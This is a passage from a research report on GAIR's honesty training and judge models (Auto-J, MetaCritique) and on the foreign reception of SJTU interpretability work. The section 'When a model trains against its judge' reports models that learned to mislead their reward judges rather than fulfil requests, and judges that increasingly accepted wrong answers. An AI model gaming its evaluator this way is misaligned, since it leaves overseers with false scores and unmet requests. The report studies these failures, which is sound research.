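Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who compare answers often prefer a confident one to a hedged one, so a reward model trained on their choices can favour a fluent but made-up answer over an admission that the model doesn't know. Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve this by itself. GAIR's LIMR, for example, had no separate reward for declining, so a guess would score no worse than declining.

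The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks could also be used in training, with a reward of zero for declining to answer. Alternatively, the model could state its confidence c and have the square of its error subtracted from its reward, which is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states 30 percent and 0.57 if it states 90 percent. The expected loss is always smallest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right, so exaggerating lowers the expected reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, also uses rewards that reflect more than whether an answer is right, to train models to reason about their uncertainty.

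*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets a similar goal without requiring the model to decline to answer. The model should state its confidence before it answers, and answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time. The user can then decide whether to rely on the answer, and may want a 60 percent guess at a film title but not at a drug dose. GAIR's Confidence method had already trained models to state their confidence in 2023, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the stated percentages were accurate.

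### Do current models admit ignorance?

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, so it is roughly the opposite of GAIR's prudence. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, at 28 percent, which was less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy.

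In a 2026 edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B first, with a hallucination rate of 1 percent. With only about a billion parameters, the model can probably answer few questions correctly, so it must decline nearly every question it can't answer, and perhaps many that it can. A low hallucination rate, like a high prudence score, is weak evidence that a model is useful.

GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, which accounts for both knowledge and wrong answers, with a score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67 percent. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer in the index, Fable 5.1 answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly and left about 9 percent unanswered. That would mean one of the best models of 2026 still guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer.

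### What sampling can't settle

Two examples in *Alignment for Honesty* show how hard it is to infer what a model knows from its answers. When asked which conductor married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*, the original model named four different people in four replies, all wrong. It was evidently making up names, and after training it declined to answer. When asked whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, the original model said no all four times. The dataset's reference answer is that he was, but Yang and colleagues found no conclusive evidence either way. The trained model apologized that it couldn't answer, then added that there was no record of such a fear.

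GAIR's method treats invented answers and learned falsehoods alike because both disagree with the reference answer. A model that consistently repeats a learned falsehood therefore counts as ignorant, even though it is honest in the ordinary sense. The researchers accept this because they expect most wrong answers to general-knowledge questions to be invented rather than learned.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* instead measures confidence by self-consistency, which is how much a model's sampled answers agree. This needs no reference answers, but it has the opposite weakness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time appears to know the answer. Using both measures would separate the two kinds of error, so developers could train a model to decline where its answers vary and correct its facts where it is consistently wrong.

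GAIR's basic threshold would also class nearly every four-option multiple-choice question as known, because ten random guesses include at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time. Multisample avoids this by keeping the proportion of correct to incorrect responses, which for random guessing gives about one answer for every three apologies.

The labels also apply only to the model that produced them. Yang and colleagues had to build a new training set for each model they tested, and further training or access to a search engine would change which questions a model can answer. The method doesn't fit longer answers, because it gives each question a single label. If a user asks for a biography and the model knows eight of ten relevant facts, it must either withhold those eight by declining or invent the other two to answer in full.

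## Can a trained judge assess answers, and who checks the judge?

In the honesty experiments, GAIR's researchers could check most replies against a quiz's answer key, but an email to one's family or a plan for a party has no such key. People can compare these answers, but human ratings are slow and expensive, and a developer may want thousands of them after every training run. A conventional reward model, fitted to human comparisons, is fast but outputs only a number. If it gives one email 0.7 and another 0.4, the developer can't tell whether the tone, the facts or the length made the difference.

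A judge model gives written reasons for its judgments. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), developers use large models as judges in tests and rewards, and also to produce and filter training data for smaller models. A judge's mistakes can therefore end up in the models it helps to train.

### How GAIR built Auto-J

In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge based on a LLaMA 2 chat model. They divided users' requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning, summarizing and writing code, and wrote 332 criteria for good answers. The criteria for a plan include feasibility, thoroughness and layout.

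Auto-J has two modes, and GPT-4 wrote the training judgments for both:

- To compare two answers, Auto-J learned from public datasets in which people had already picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 compared each pair using the criteria for that scenario and explained its choice. The researchers discarded the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the human choice, which left 3,436 examples.
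- To rate one answer, Auto-J learned from 960 examples. GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged them and added a rating.

The researchers left the criteria out of Auto-J's own input because early versions given the criteria often just paraphrased them. Auto-J had to learn what matters in each scenario from GPT-4's judgments.

Language models that compare two answers often favour the answer in a particular position, such as the first. To reduce this bias, the researchers included every pair twice, once in each order, and changed the judgment to match.

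The comparison with human choices filtered out wrong verdicts but not bad reasons, so if GPT-4 picked the right email for a mistaken reason, the example stayed in the training data. The single-answer ratings had no such filter.

### How well Auto-J agreed with people

The researchers tested the judges of the time on 1,392 pairs with human labels. A verdict counted as agreement only if the judge gave it in both orders and it matched the human label. The last column of this table divides the second figure by the first, and all figures are percentages:

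| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people | Agreement when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.9 | 61.9 | 72 |
| Auto-J | 83.4 | 54.8 | 66 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 69.9 | 45.9 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 62.5 | 42.7 | 68 |
| Claude-2 | 63.1 | 42.4 | 67 |

Developers have long since replaced all of these models, but the scores still show where Auto-J's advantage came from. Auto-J beat ChatGPT by 12 points overall, but when ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both orders, it matched people slightly more often than Auto-J did. Those consistent verdicts may have been on easier pairs, but most of Auto-J's lead still seems to come from its resistance to position bias, which the swapped training pairs were meant to provide.

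Writing out reasons did not make Auto-J's verdicts more accurate. A version that gave only its decision agreed with people 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for a conventional reward model trained on the same pairs. The benefit of a critique is that a person can check it, and Auto-J's critiques need checking. One of the paper's showcase examples, a critique of a grilled salmon recipe, lists "the absence of specific temperatures or cooking times" as a flaw, then quotes the recipe's cooking times for both sides of the fish.

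Graduate students preferred Auto-J's critiques in 46.1 percent of 232 comparisons and GPT-4's in 36.2 percent. The rest were ties. When GPT-4 judged these critiques, it almost never declared a tie. Li and colleagues suggest that the clear structure of Auto-J's critiques may have led GPT-4 to give less weight to their content.

In December 2023, the team released a 6-billion-parameter version that judges both Chinese and English, according to its code repository (GAIR-NLP, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, 2023). The lab later applied the same idea to harmful content. *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a judge that evaluates safety with written critiques.

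### MetaCritique: grading the critique

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, developed a way to score critiques such as the one about the salmon. Their method, MetaCritique, has three steps, all of which GPT-4 carries out:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. It splits both critiques into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves.
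3. It decides whether each claim in the tested critique is correct, and whether the tested critique covers each claim in the reference critique.

The scores are

precision = correct claims / all claims in the tested critique

recall = reference claims covered / all reference claims

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a critique makes five claims, four of them correct, and covers three of the six points in the reference. Its precision is 0.80, its recall 0.50 and its F1 about 0.62. F1 is closer to the lower of the two scores, so a cautious critique that makes a single correct point gets only 0.29, despite perfect precision.

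To test MetaCritique, postgraduate students labelled the claims in 300 critiques, 100 written by people and 200 by language models. GPT-4's labels matched the students' labels 85 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as another student's did. MetaCritique's F1 scores correlated with the students' scores at 0.84 for human critiques and 0.89 for model critiques. When GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

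This comparison favours MetaCritique, because the students' scores used the same formula, GPT-4 references and list of claims. The high correlations show that GPT-4 can label claims much as a student would, but not that the references were complete or that F1 is a good measure of a critique. In a separate check, annotators rated the reference answers and critiques at about 6.5 out of 7.

More independent support comes from an experiment in which GPT-4 revised answers using either the better or the worse of two critiques, as ranked by MetaCritique. Revisions based on the higher-ranked critique won more often, including when people compared them. The researchers acknowledge that the method is less suitable for creative work, because a reference critique can't contain every good suggestion for a poem.

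### How GPT-4's errors enter the score

In MetaCritique's ranking, Auto-J had an F1 score of 71.1 percent, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 68.7 and human critics at 64.0. The human critics had the highest precision, at 83.2 percent compared with 76.4 for Auto-J, but lower recall. Their critiques averaged 3.3 claims, while the models' critiques in the test set averaged 8.1. Another GAIR paper, *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), cites MetaCritique in calling Auto-J the best critique model besides GPT-4.

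GPT-4 wrote both the critiques that Auto-J learned from and the references used to measure recall. Auto-J learned to raise the points that GPT-4 raises, so it probably scores higher than an equally good critic that raises different points.

In the invented example, suppose one of GPT-4's six reference points is false, and the critique covers three of the other five. If the critic adds the false point, GPT-4 will probably mark it as correct. Precision then rises to 5/6, recall to 4/6 and F1 from 0.62 to 0.74. If the critic instead adds a true point that GPT-4 wrongly marks as false, precision falls to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57. The score therefore rewards agreement with GPT-4 even where GPT-4 is wrong.

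A second model could check GPT-4's references, but that model would need checking too. The usual way to end this chain of checks is to ask people, and *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes human evaluation as the gold standard for judges.

### What people and models prefer

Human preferences are biased too. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues at GAIR used real conversations between users and models to compare the preferences of people and 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own views, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

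The study also showed that developers can exploit a judge's preferences. Adapting a model to those preferences raised its scores, and adding traits the judge disfavors lowered them. Scores changed by as much as 0.59 on the ten-point scale of MT-Bench and 31.94 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two popular tests that use model judges.

More capable judges still often disagree with people. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested recent models on SHP, a collection of human preferences from Reddit that also supplied some of Auto-J's data. Kimi-K3 agreed with the human choice 59.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.2 percent, while random guessing would give 50 percent. Reweighting raised these figures to 68.9 and 68.1 percent. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from judges and people weighing qualities differently, rather than from judges failing to recognize them.

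Such averages can hide a poor grasp of particular cases. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model can reproduce the overall "shape" of human opinions about code without learning what drives people's decisions in specific cases. Models and people may also differ on safety. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about four percentage points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it.

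Judges may also favour text written by language models, including their own. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models prefer such text. For comparison, research assistants made similar choices. They chose GPT-4's product description over a human one in only 59 of 214 cases, but they preferred its abstracts of scientific papers. Preferring a model's text is therefore not always a bias, because the text is sometimes better.

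*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found little self-preference among four models that judged how badly AI agents had misbehaved. Letting the models judge their own runs would have changed the final verdict on 6 of 318 runs and would not have changed any model's rank. Taking the median of four judges limits the influence of any one of them, so this result doesn't show that a single judge would assess its own runs as fairly.

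### Judges that reason

Auto-J was an early generative reward model, one that writes text before giving a verdict. Newer ones reason at much greater length. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 among those that learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Many judges now also use rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria for a particular task. These resemble Auto-J's criteria, but the judge may write them itself for each request. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) points out that writing and applying rubrics for every answer takes considerable extra computation, and tries to compress the reasoning into internal vectors. That would save computation but remove the written reasons that people could check.

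Current benchmarks test for particular weaknesses of judges:

- JudgeBench pairs an objectively correct answer with a plausible wrong one by the same model, as *FastGuide* (2026) describes. A judge can't succeed by recognizing an author's style.
- RM-Bench tests whether a judge puts substance before style. The worse answer may contain one small but decisive error.
- RewardBench 2 gives the judge four answers to rate and covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions, among other things.
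- OSReward contains records of AI agents that operate computers. *OSReward* (2026) reports separately how many successes a judge accepts and how many failures it catches. A judge that rejects everything catches every failure, but its average on the two measures is only 50 percent.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) combined eight verdicts from a small model and gave it written criteria. This raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 81.5 percent, matching the accuracy of eight verdicts from the full-size model at about a quarter of the cost. Combining verdicts averages out a model's random errors, but not a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers.

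### When a model trains against its judge

A benchmark tests a judge on existing answers. Reinforcement learning keeps changing a model's answers to raise their scores, so the new answers may contain errors that weren't in the benchmark.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested trained judges against a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used these judges to train other models, and had the gold-standard judge grade the results. After training, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard to a fairly similar degree on a fixed test. But models trained with non-reasoning judges soon got higher scores from their own judge and lower ones from the gold standard. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics did not solve the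 problem. Models trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from both their own judge and the gold standard.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to mislead the judges instead of fulfilling the requests. The same kind of answer fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative writing tasks, a trained 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. The reasoning judges worked this well only if they had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning. They may have learned its weaknesses along with its skill, which would explain why an answer that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one.

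Grade-school mathematics allows a stricter test because the correct answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small models on such problems with judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 judges. The last row is a control in which a program rewarded only correct answers. All figures are percentages:

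| Source of reward | Correct on new problems, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 61 → 43 | 56 → 98 |
| 3B judge | 61 → 59 | 36 → 78 |
| 7B judge | 61 → 61 | 22 → 54 |
| Correct answers | 61 → 65 | – |

The largest judge prevented a decline but produced no improvement, and it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers at the end. One answer it accepted was right at every step except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, so better judges help. The models were small and the training runs short, and an even smaller model didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards. The rates may therefore differ a lot for the models that companies train.

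Training can have side effects even when it succeeds overall. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages trained with a judge that writes verdicts. The model improved in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but it began to wrap short answers in whole sentences. When asked for English, its use of the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, often because it copied the Indian-language source text. The developers compared the judge only with labels from other models, not with the preferences of people who speak these languages.

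### What ends the regress

If judging were always easier than answering, a weaker judge could supervise a strong model and the regress would matter less, but the evidence is mixed. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that models were closer to human preferences when they evaluated text than when they wrote it. But other research suggests that models can sometimes write better than they can evaluate. In the MetaCritique experiments, GPT-4 was three to six points less accurate at checking claims if it didn't first write its own answer, so its judging depended partly on its ability to answer.

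A stronger judge or a panel of judges reduces errors, but their verdicts still need checking. In the study of misbehaving agents, at least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5 percent of runs, but models trained on similar text can agree on the same mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a final evaluation is circular if it uses the same family of judges that supplied the training reward. Changing families isn't always enough. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, answers that fooled a Qwen judge also fooled two OpenAI models.

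Giving the judge extra information makes its task easier. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge gets a source passage and a rubric, while the model in training gets only the question. As their main check, the researchers showed that rewards also rose on questions held out from training. But the same judge graded those questions, and a trick that fools it on one question may fool it on others. They acknowledge they have not yet measured how well the judge agrees with people.

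A judge can be checked without relying on another judge when independent facts establish which answers are correct. JudgeBench and *CriticBench* (2024) both use such facts. *CriticBench* measures how reliably a model identifies answers known to be wrong. It also has the model correct each answer using its own critique, which partly tests whether the critique was useful. Such tests cover mathematics, code and factual questions, so using the same judge for advice or essays assumes that its skill carries over.

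People have to do the checking for advice and essays, but they don't have to read everything. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has rubrics that people have verified. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has a strong model apply these rubrics to new answers, so people only need to check the criteria once. The model can still make errors when it applies them.

Experts can also audit a random sample of a judge's verdicts. If they find 20 mistakes in 200, the judge's error rate is about 10 percent, give or take four points. The 7B judge in Wang's experiment accepted 22 percent of wrong answers before training and 54 percent near the end, so the sample has to come from the model's latest answers. The experts should also look up facts and take their time, since a GAIR study found that people who just pick the answer they like better tend to overlook errors.

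## How have researchers outside China received the two programs?

Zhang's lab has a long record of conference papers, but the clearest use of its ideas abroad comes from a single group in California. Researchers outside China have worked more directly with GAIR's models, mostly to test them.

### The lab's conference record

Between 2021 and 2026, Zhang's lab published at least 15 papers on interactions at four leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision:

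| Conference | Subjects of the papers |
|---|---|
| ICLR | Dropout and transferable attacks (2021), the representation bottleneck (2022), ways to mask a variable (2023), the sparsity theorem and shared interactions (2024), legal judgments (2026) |
| ICML | Symbolic concepts, HarsanyiNet and Bayesian networks (2023), changes in knowledge from layer to layer (2024) |
| NeurIPS | Adversarial attacks (2021), the difficulty of learning complex concepts (2023), the two phases of training (2024) |
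| CVPR | Sparse concepts (2023) |

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, by Deng, Ren and colleagues, received the highest distinction, an oral presentation at ICLR 2022. It reported that neural networks have trouble with interactions of medium complexity. ICLR selected 55 papers for oral presentation that year, about one in 62 of the 3,391 submissions listed in its fact sheet (ICLR, 2022).

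Every submission that year had at least three reviews, so acceptance means that a few specialists found a paper sound and interesting enough to publish. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments, and they don't have to agree with every claim. Acceptance is also weak evidence of opinion outside China, because the reviewers are anonymous and some of them work in China.

In some of the accepted papers, the researchers themselves express doubts about interactions. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, published at ICML in 2023, Li and Zhang wrote that there was still no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts. At ICLR a year later, Chen and colleagues wrote that interactions generalize too poorly to be easily considered faithful patterns, and proposed their method of finding shared interactions as a remedy. By accepting such papers, the conferences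 did not endorse the bolder claims the lab makes elsewhere.

The lab is also careful on this point in its latest ICLR paper, *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, the published version of its audit of legal judgments. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that matching a model's outputs only "partially guarantees" that the interactions are patterns the model uses.

### Who calls the theory a foundation?

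In May 2025, He and colleagues wrote that the accurate match between interactions and a network's outputs "has been widely regarded" as the foundation of interaction-based explanation. They support this by citing four works whose first authors are Dongrui Liu, Jie Ren, Qihan Ren and Huilin Zhou. The Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning lists all four researchers as members.

A second passage in the same report calls universal matching and sparsity "foundational pillars" of the field. It cites three works, two from the first four and one by Li and Zhang. Among Zhou and colleagues, only Shih-Han Chan seems to list a foreign affiliation, the University of California, San Diego, alongside SJTU. These citations show that the lab builds on its own theory, as most long research programs do, but they are not evidence that outsiders regard it as a foundation.

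The total number of citations would have a similar flaw, because it would include citations from the lab's many later papers. A useful count would separate out citations by former members and check whether the remaining papers use the theory or only cite it. Zhang writes in his essay that a research direction stays alive because of the essential problems it has yet to treat mathematically, not because of its papers or citations.

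In April 2026, a presenter at Seoul National University's IDEA Lab explained the sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues and listed it among eight of the Shanghai lab's papers. The slides go through the proof's three assumptions and mention the condition that positive and negative effects must not fully cancel. They contain no new experiments or objections, so the seminar is evidence that people in Korea read the work, but not that researchers there build on it.

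### What the Berkeley group took from the lab

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built on the idea of sparsity in developing SPEX and ProxySPEX, two fast methods for finding interactions. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX on the premise that a few interactions often drive a language model's output. The works they cite for this include papers from 2023 and 2024 by "Ren et al.", whose dates and subject match the lab's papers on sparsity.

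Kang and colleagues also cite other groups and add their own experiments, so SPEX doesn't depend on the lab's proof. If a model's interactions were not sparse, SPEX's formula would predict the scores on new masks badly, and the researchers would notice.

In the ProxySPEX paper, Butler and colleagues credit "Ren et al." with showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have sparse spectra, meaning that only a few of their Fourier coefficients are large. If the citation is to the lab's theorem, this claim goes further than the proof, which concerns AND effects rather than Fourier coefficients. An AND effect among k words converts to 2^k Fourier coefficients of equal size. Forty AND effects of up to three words become at most 320 coefficients, but a single AND effect among ten words becomes 1,024. The theorem therefore supports SPEX only if the salient interactions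 are few and each involves few words. Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions they find involve fewer than five inputs.

The Berkeley group gave up the dividend formula because it amplifies noise, especially for large combinations. It did not use the lab's AND-OR extraction even for comparison, and that method would have been impractical for such long texts. The group compared SPEX with LIME and SHAP, which score single inputs, and with other interaction measures such as Faith-Shap, which covers all combinations up to a chosen size. Berkeley therefore shares a premise with the lab, which several sources support, but does not use its tools.

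Butler and colleagues have also studied interactions between components inside the network, which the lab's own work on language models does not cover. They switched attention heads on and off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered exam questions from MMLU. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. By taking interactions into account, they could remove more heads than with a method that scores each head separately. They describe identifying which inputs matter together as "a vital precursor and complement" to mechanistic interpretability.

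This is a concrete link between interactions and research on circuits, but it comes from the Fourier version, so a mechanistic interpretability researcher could use ProxySPEX without reading any papers by Zhang's lab.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an assessment of interpretability methods, lists AI safety researchers among SPEX's potential users because they want proof that a model reasons correctly. It also finds that complex logical relations between words remain hard for researchers to interpret. Human annotators had listed the parts of a text that a reader needs, without showing how those parts relate. Comparing that list with SPEX's results can confirm that the model used the right parts, but not that it combined them correctly. The assessment uses a framework that SPEX co-author Bin Yu helped develop, so it isn't hostile to SPEX.

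The lab's lists of AND and OR effects have the same difficulty. Chen, Huang and colleagues also began their legal audit with a flat list of labelled phrases, and had to add their own rule for deciding which combinations are reliable.

### How foreign researchers use GAIR's work

GAIR releases models and datasets that anyone can use. Groups led by researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany and at Berkeley ran the independent tests of LIMR and LIMO.

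These tests are stronger evidence of interest than a citation, because the researchers spent time and computation on GAIR's models. They don't show approval, since both groups were studying the models and their results weakened some of GAIR's claims. If a foreign developer trained its own product on LIMO's examples, that would be better evidence that GAIR had changed practice abroad.

Auto-J, GAIR's judge model from 2023, is less useful today because better judges are available. Some of these also explain their judgments in writing, but that doesn't prove their developers learned from Auto-J.

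GAIR had an advantage in reaching foreign readers because LIMA, a paper mostly from Meta, had already made "less is more" familiar. Readers who knew LIMA could immediately understand the claim in GAIR's LIMO.

GAIR also builds on work from abroad. Its 43 public repositories include WindowsAgentArena-V2, a revision of a Microsoft benchmark for agents that operate Windows, and Anole, which extends Meta's Chameleon model to generate text and images together. GAIR's results are easier to compare with those of foreign researchers because both groups use many of the same models and benchmarks.

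### Contact with AI safety researchers

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, hosted a talk on interactions by Huiqi Deng in April 2025, titled *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (Deng, 2025). She spoke about research from "our group". Deng is on the lab's member list and led the work on the representation bottleneck, and she is now an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

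Deng began with two weaknesses of current explanations. Popular heatmap methods may highlight the same regions of a picture for "cat" as for "dog", and explanations often fail to help developers repair a network. She argued that interactions partly address both problems. They show which features work together, and their complexity is related to poor generalization and adversarial attacks.

The point about attacks comes from *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that attacks mainly change high-order interactions. It also found that networks trained to resist attacks owed their robustness to low-order interactions specific to each category, such as a combination of a few regions typical of one kind of object.

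Like safety researchers, the lab is concerned with resistance to attacks. But Deng didn't discuss alignment, deception or hidden goals, and an invitation to speak doesn't show that anyone in the audience later used the method. One of her examples was the joint effect of "never", "fails" and "impress". Kang and colleagues had introduced SPEX two months earlier with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", so she probably knew of the Berkeley work.

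Leading developers have so far used tools from outside the two programs in their safety work. Anthropic's published audits, for example, use methods that examine a model's internals.

Neither SJTU group presents itself mainly as a safety lab. Zhang's lab says it wants to unify different explanations of networks and find what successful methods have in common, and GAIR describes its focus as generative AI research. Yet Zhang's lab calls its legal audit a "risk warning", and GAIR has trained models to admit ignorance and built a judge for harmful content. Whether the two groups belong in an account of Chinese AI safety research therefore depends on if the account goes by what researchers study or by what they call their work.

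### Why one program is easier to take up than the other

Language is a weak explanation for the difference, because the lab writes its conference papers in English. Foreign researchers who don't read Chinese do miss the discussion on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site where Zhang has posted about his research since 2018. The lab's English web page links seven papers to Chinese blog posts and thirteen to videos in English. A simpler obstacle may be that the newest dated papers on that page are from 2022, and the sparsity theorem isn't there.

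Differences in vocabulary probably matter more. Game theorists call the lab's AND interaction a Harsanyi dividend, and the Berkeley group calls it a Möbius coefficient. Others use "degree" for what the lab calls "order". Someone who searches for one set of terms can easily miss work that uses another. The Berkeley researchers made the connection, but they already worked on the same mathematics. A researcher who studies attention heads has less reason to look for it.

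The lab also has few recent co-authors abroad who could introduce its methods to their own groups. All nine authors of the 2026 legal paper work in mainland China or Hong Kong. The lab worked with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and the company UniDT on *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (May 2026). Zhang's best-known American connection was Song-Chun Zhu, with whom Zhang worked in Los Angeles, but Zhu moved to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing institute. Liu's time in Pittsburgh, by contrast, led to joint work with Meta.

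Technical doubts are the best-documented reason for not adopting the lab's method, because the Berkeley researchers explained why they abandoned the dividend formula. The lab's own papers also raise doubts because their claims differ. According to He and colleagues, interactions can "strictly" restate a network's detailed logic, but Chen, Huang and colleagues claim only a partial guarantee.

The papers also differ on how short the explanation should be. Under the theorem, the number of salient interactions grows roughly as n^p. Estimates of p range from 0.9 to 1.2 in the work of He and colleagues, but Chen, Huang and colleagues usually find values between 1.5 and 2.0. For ten words, n^p is about 8 to 16 in the first range and 32 to 100 in the second. The difference may come from the models and texts, but it leaves outsiders unsure what the theorem guarantees.

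LIMO is also easier for a new user to apply than the interaction method. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model on LIMO's 800 examples and compare its score on a public test. A researcher who extracts interactions gets a list of combinations and still has to decide whether they are good or bad reasons for the model's answer. Outside auditors without access to a model's internals have the most to gain from interactions, but they can now use SPEX or ProxySPEX instead of the lab's method.
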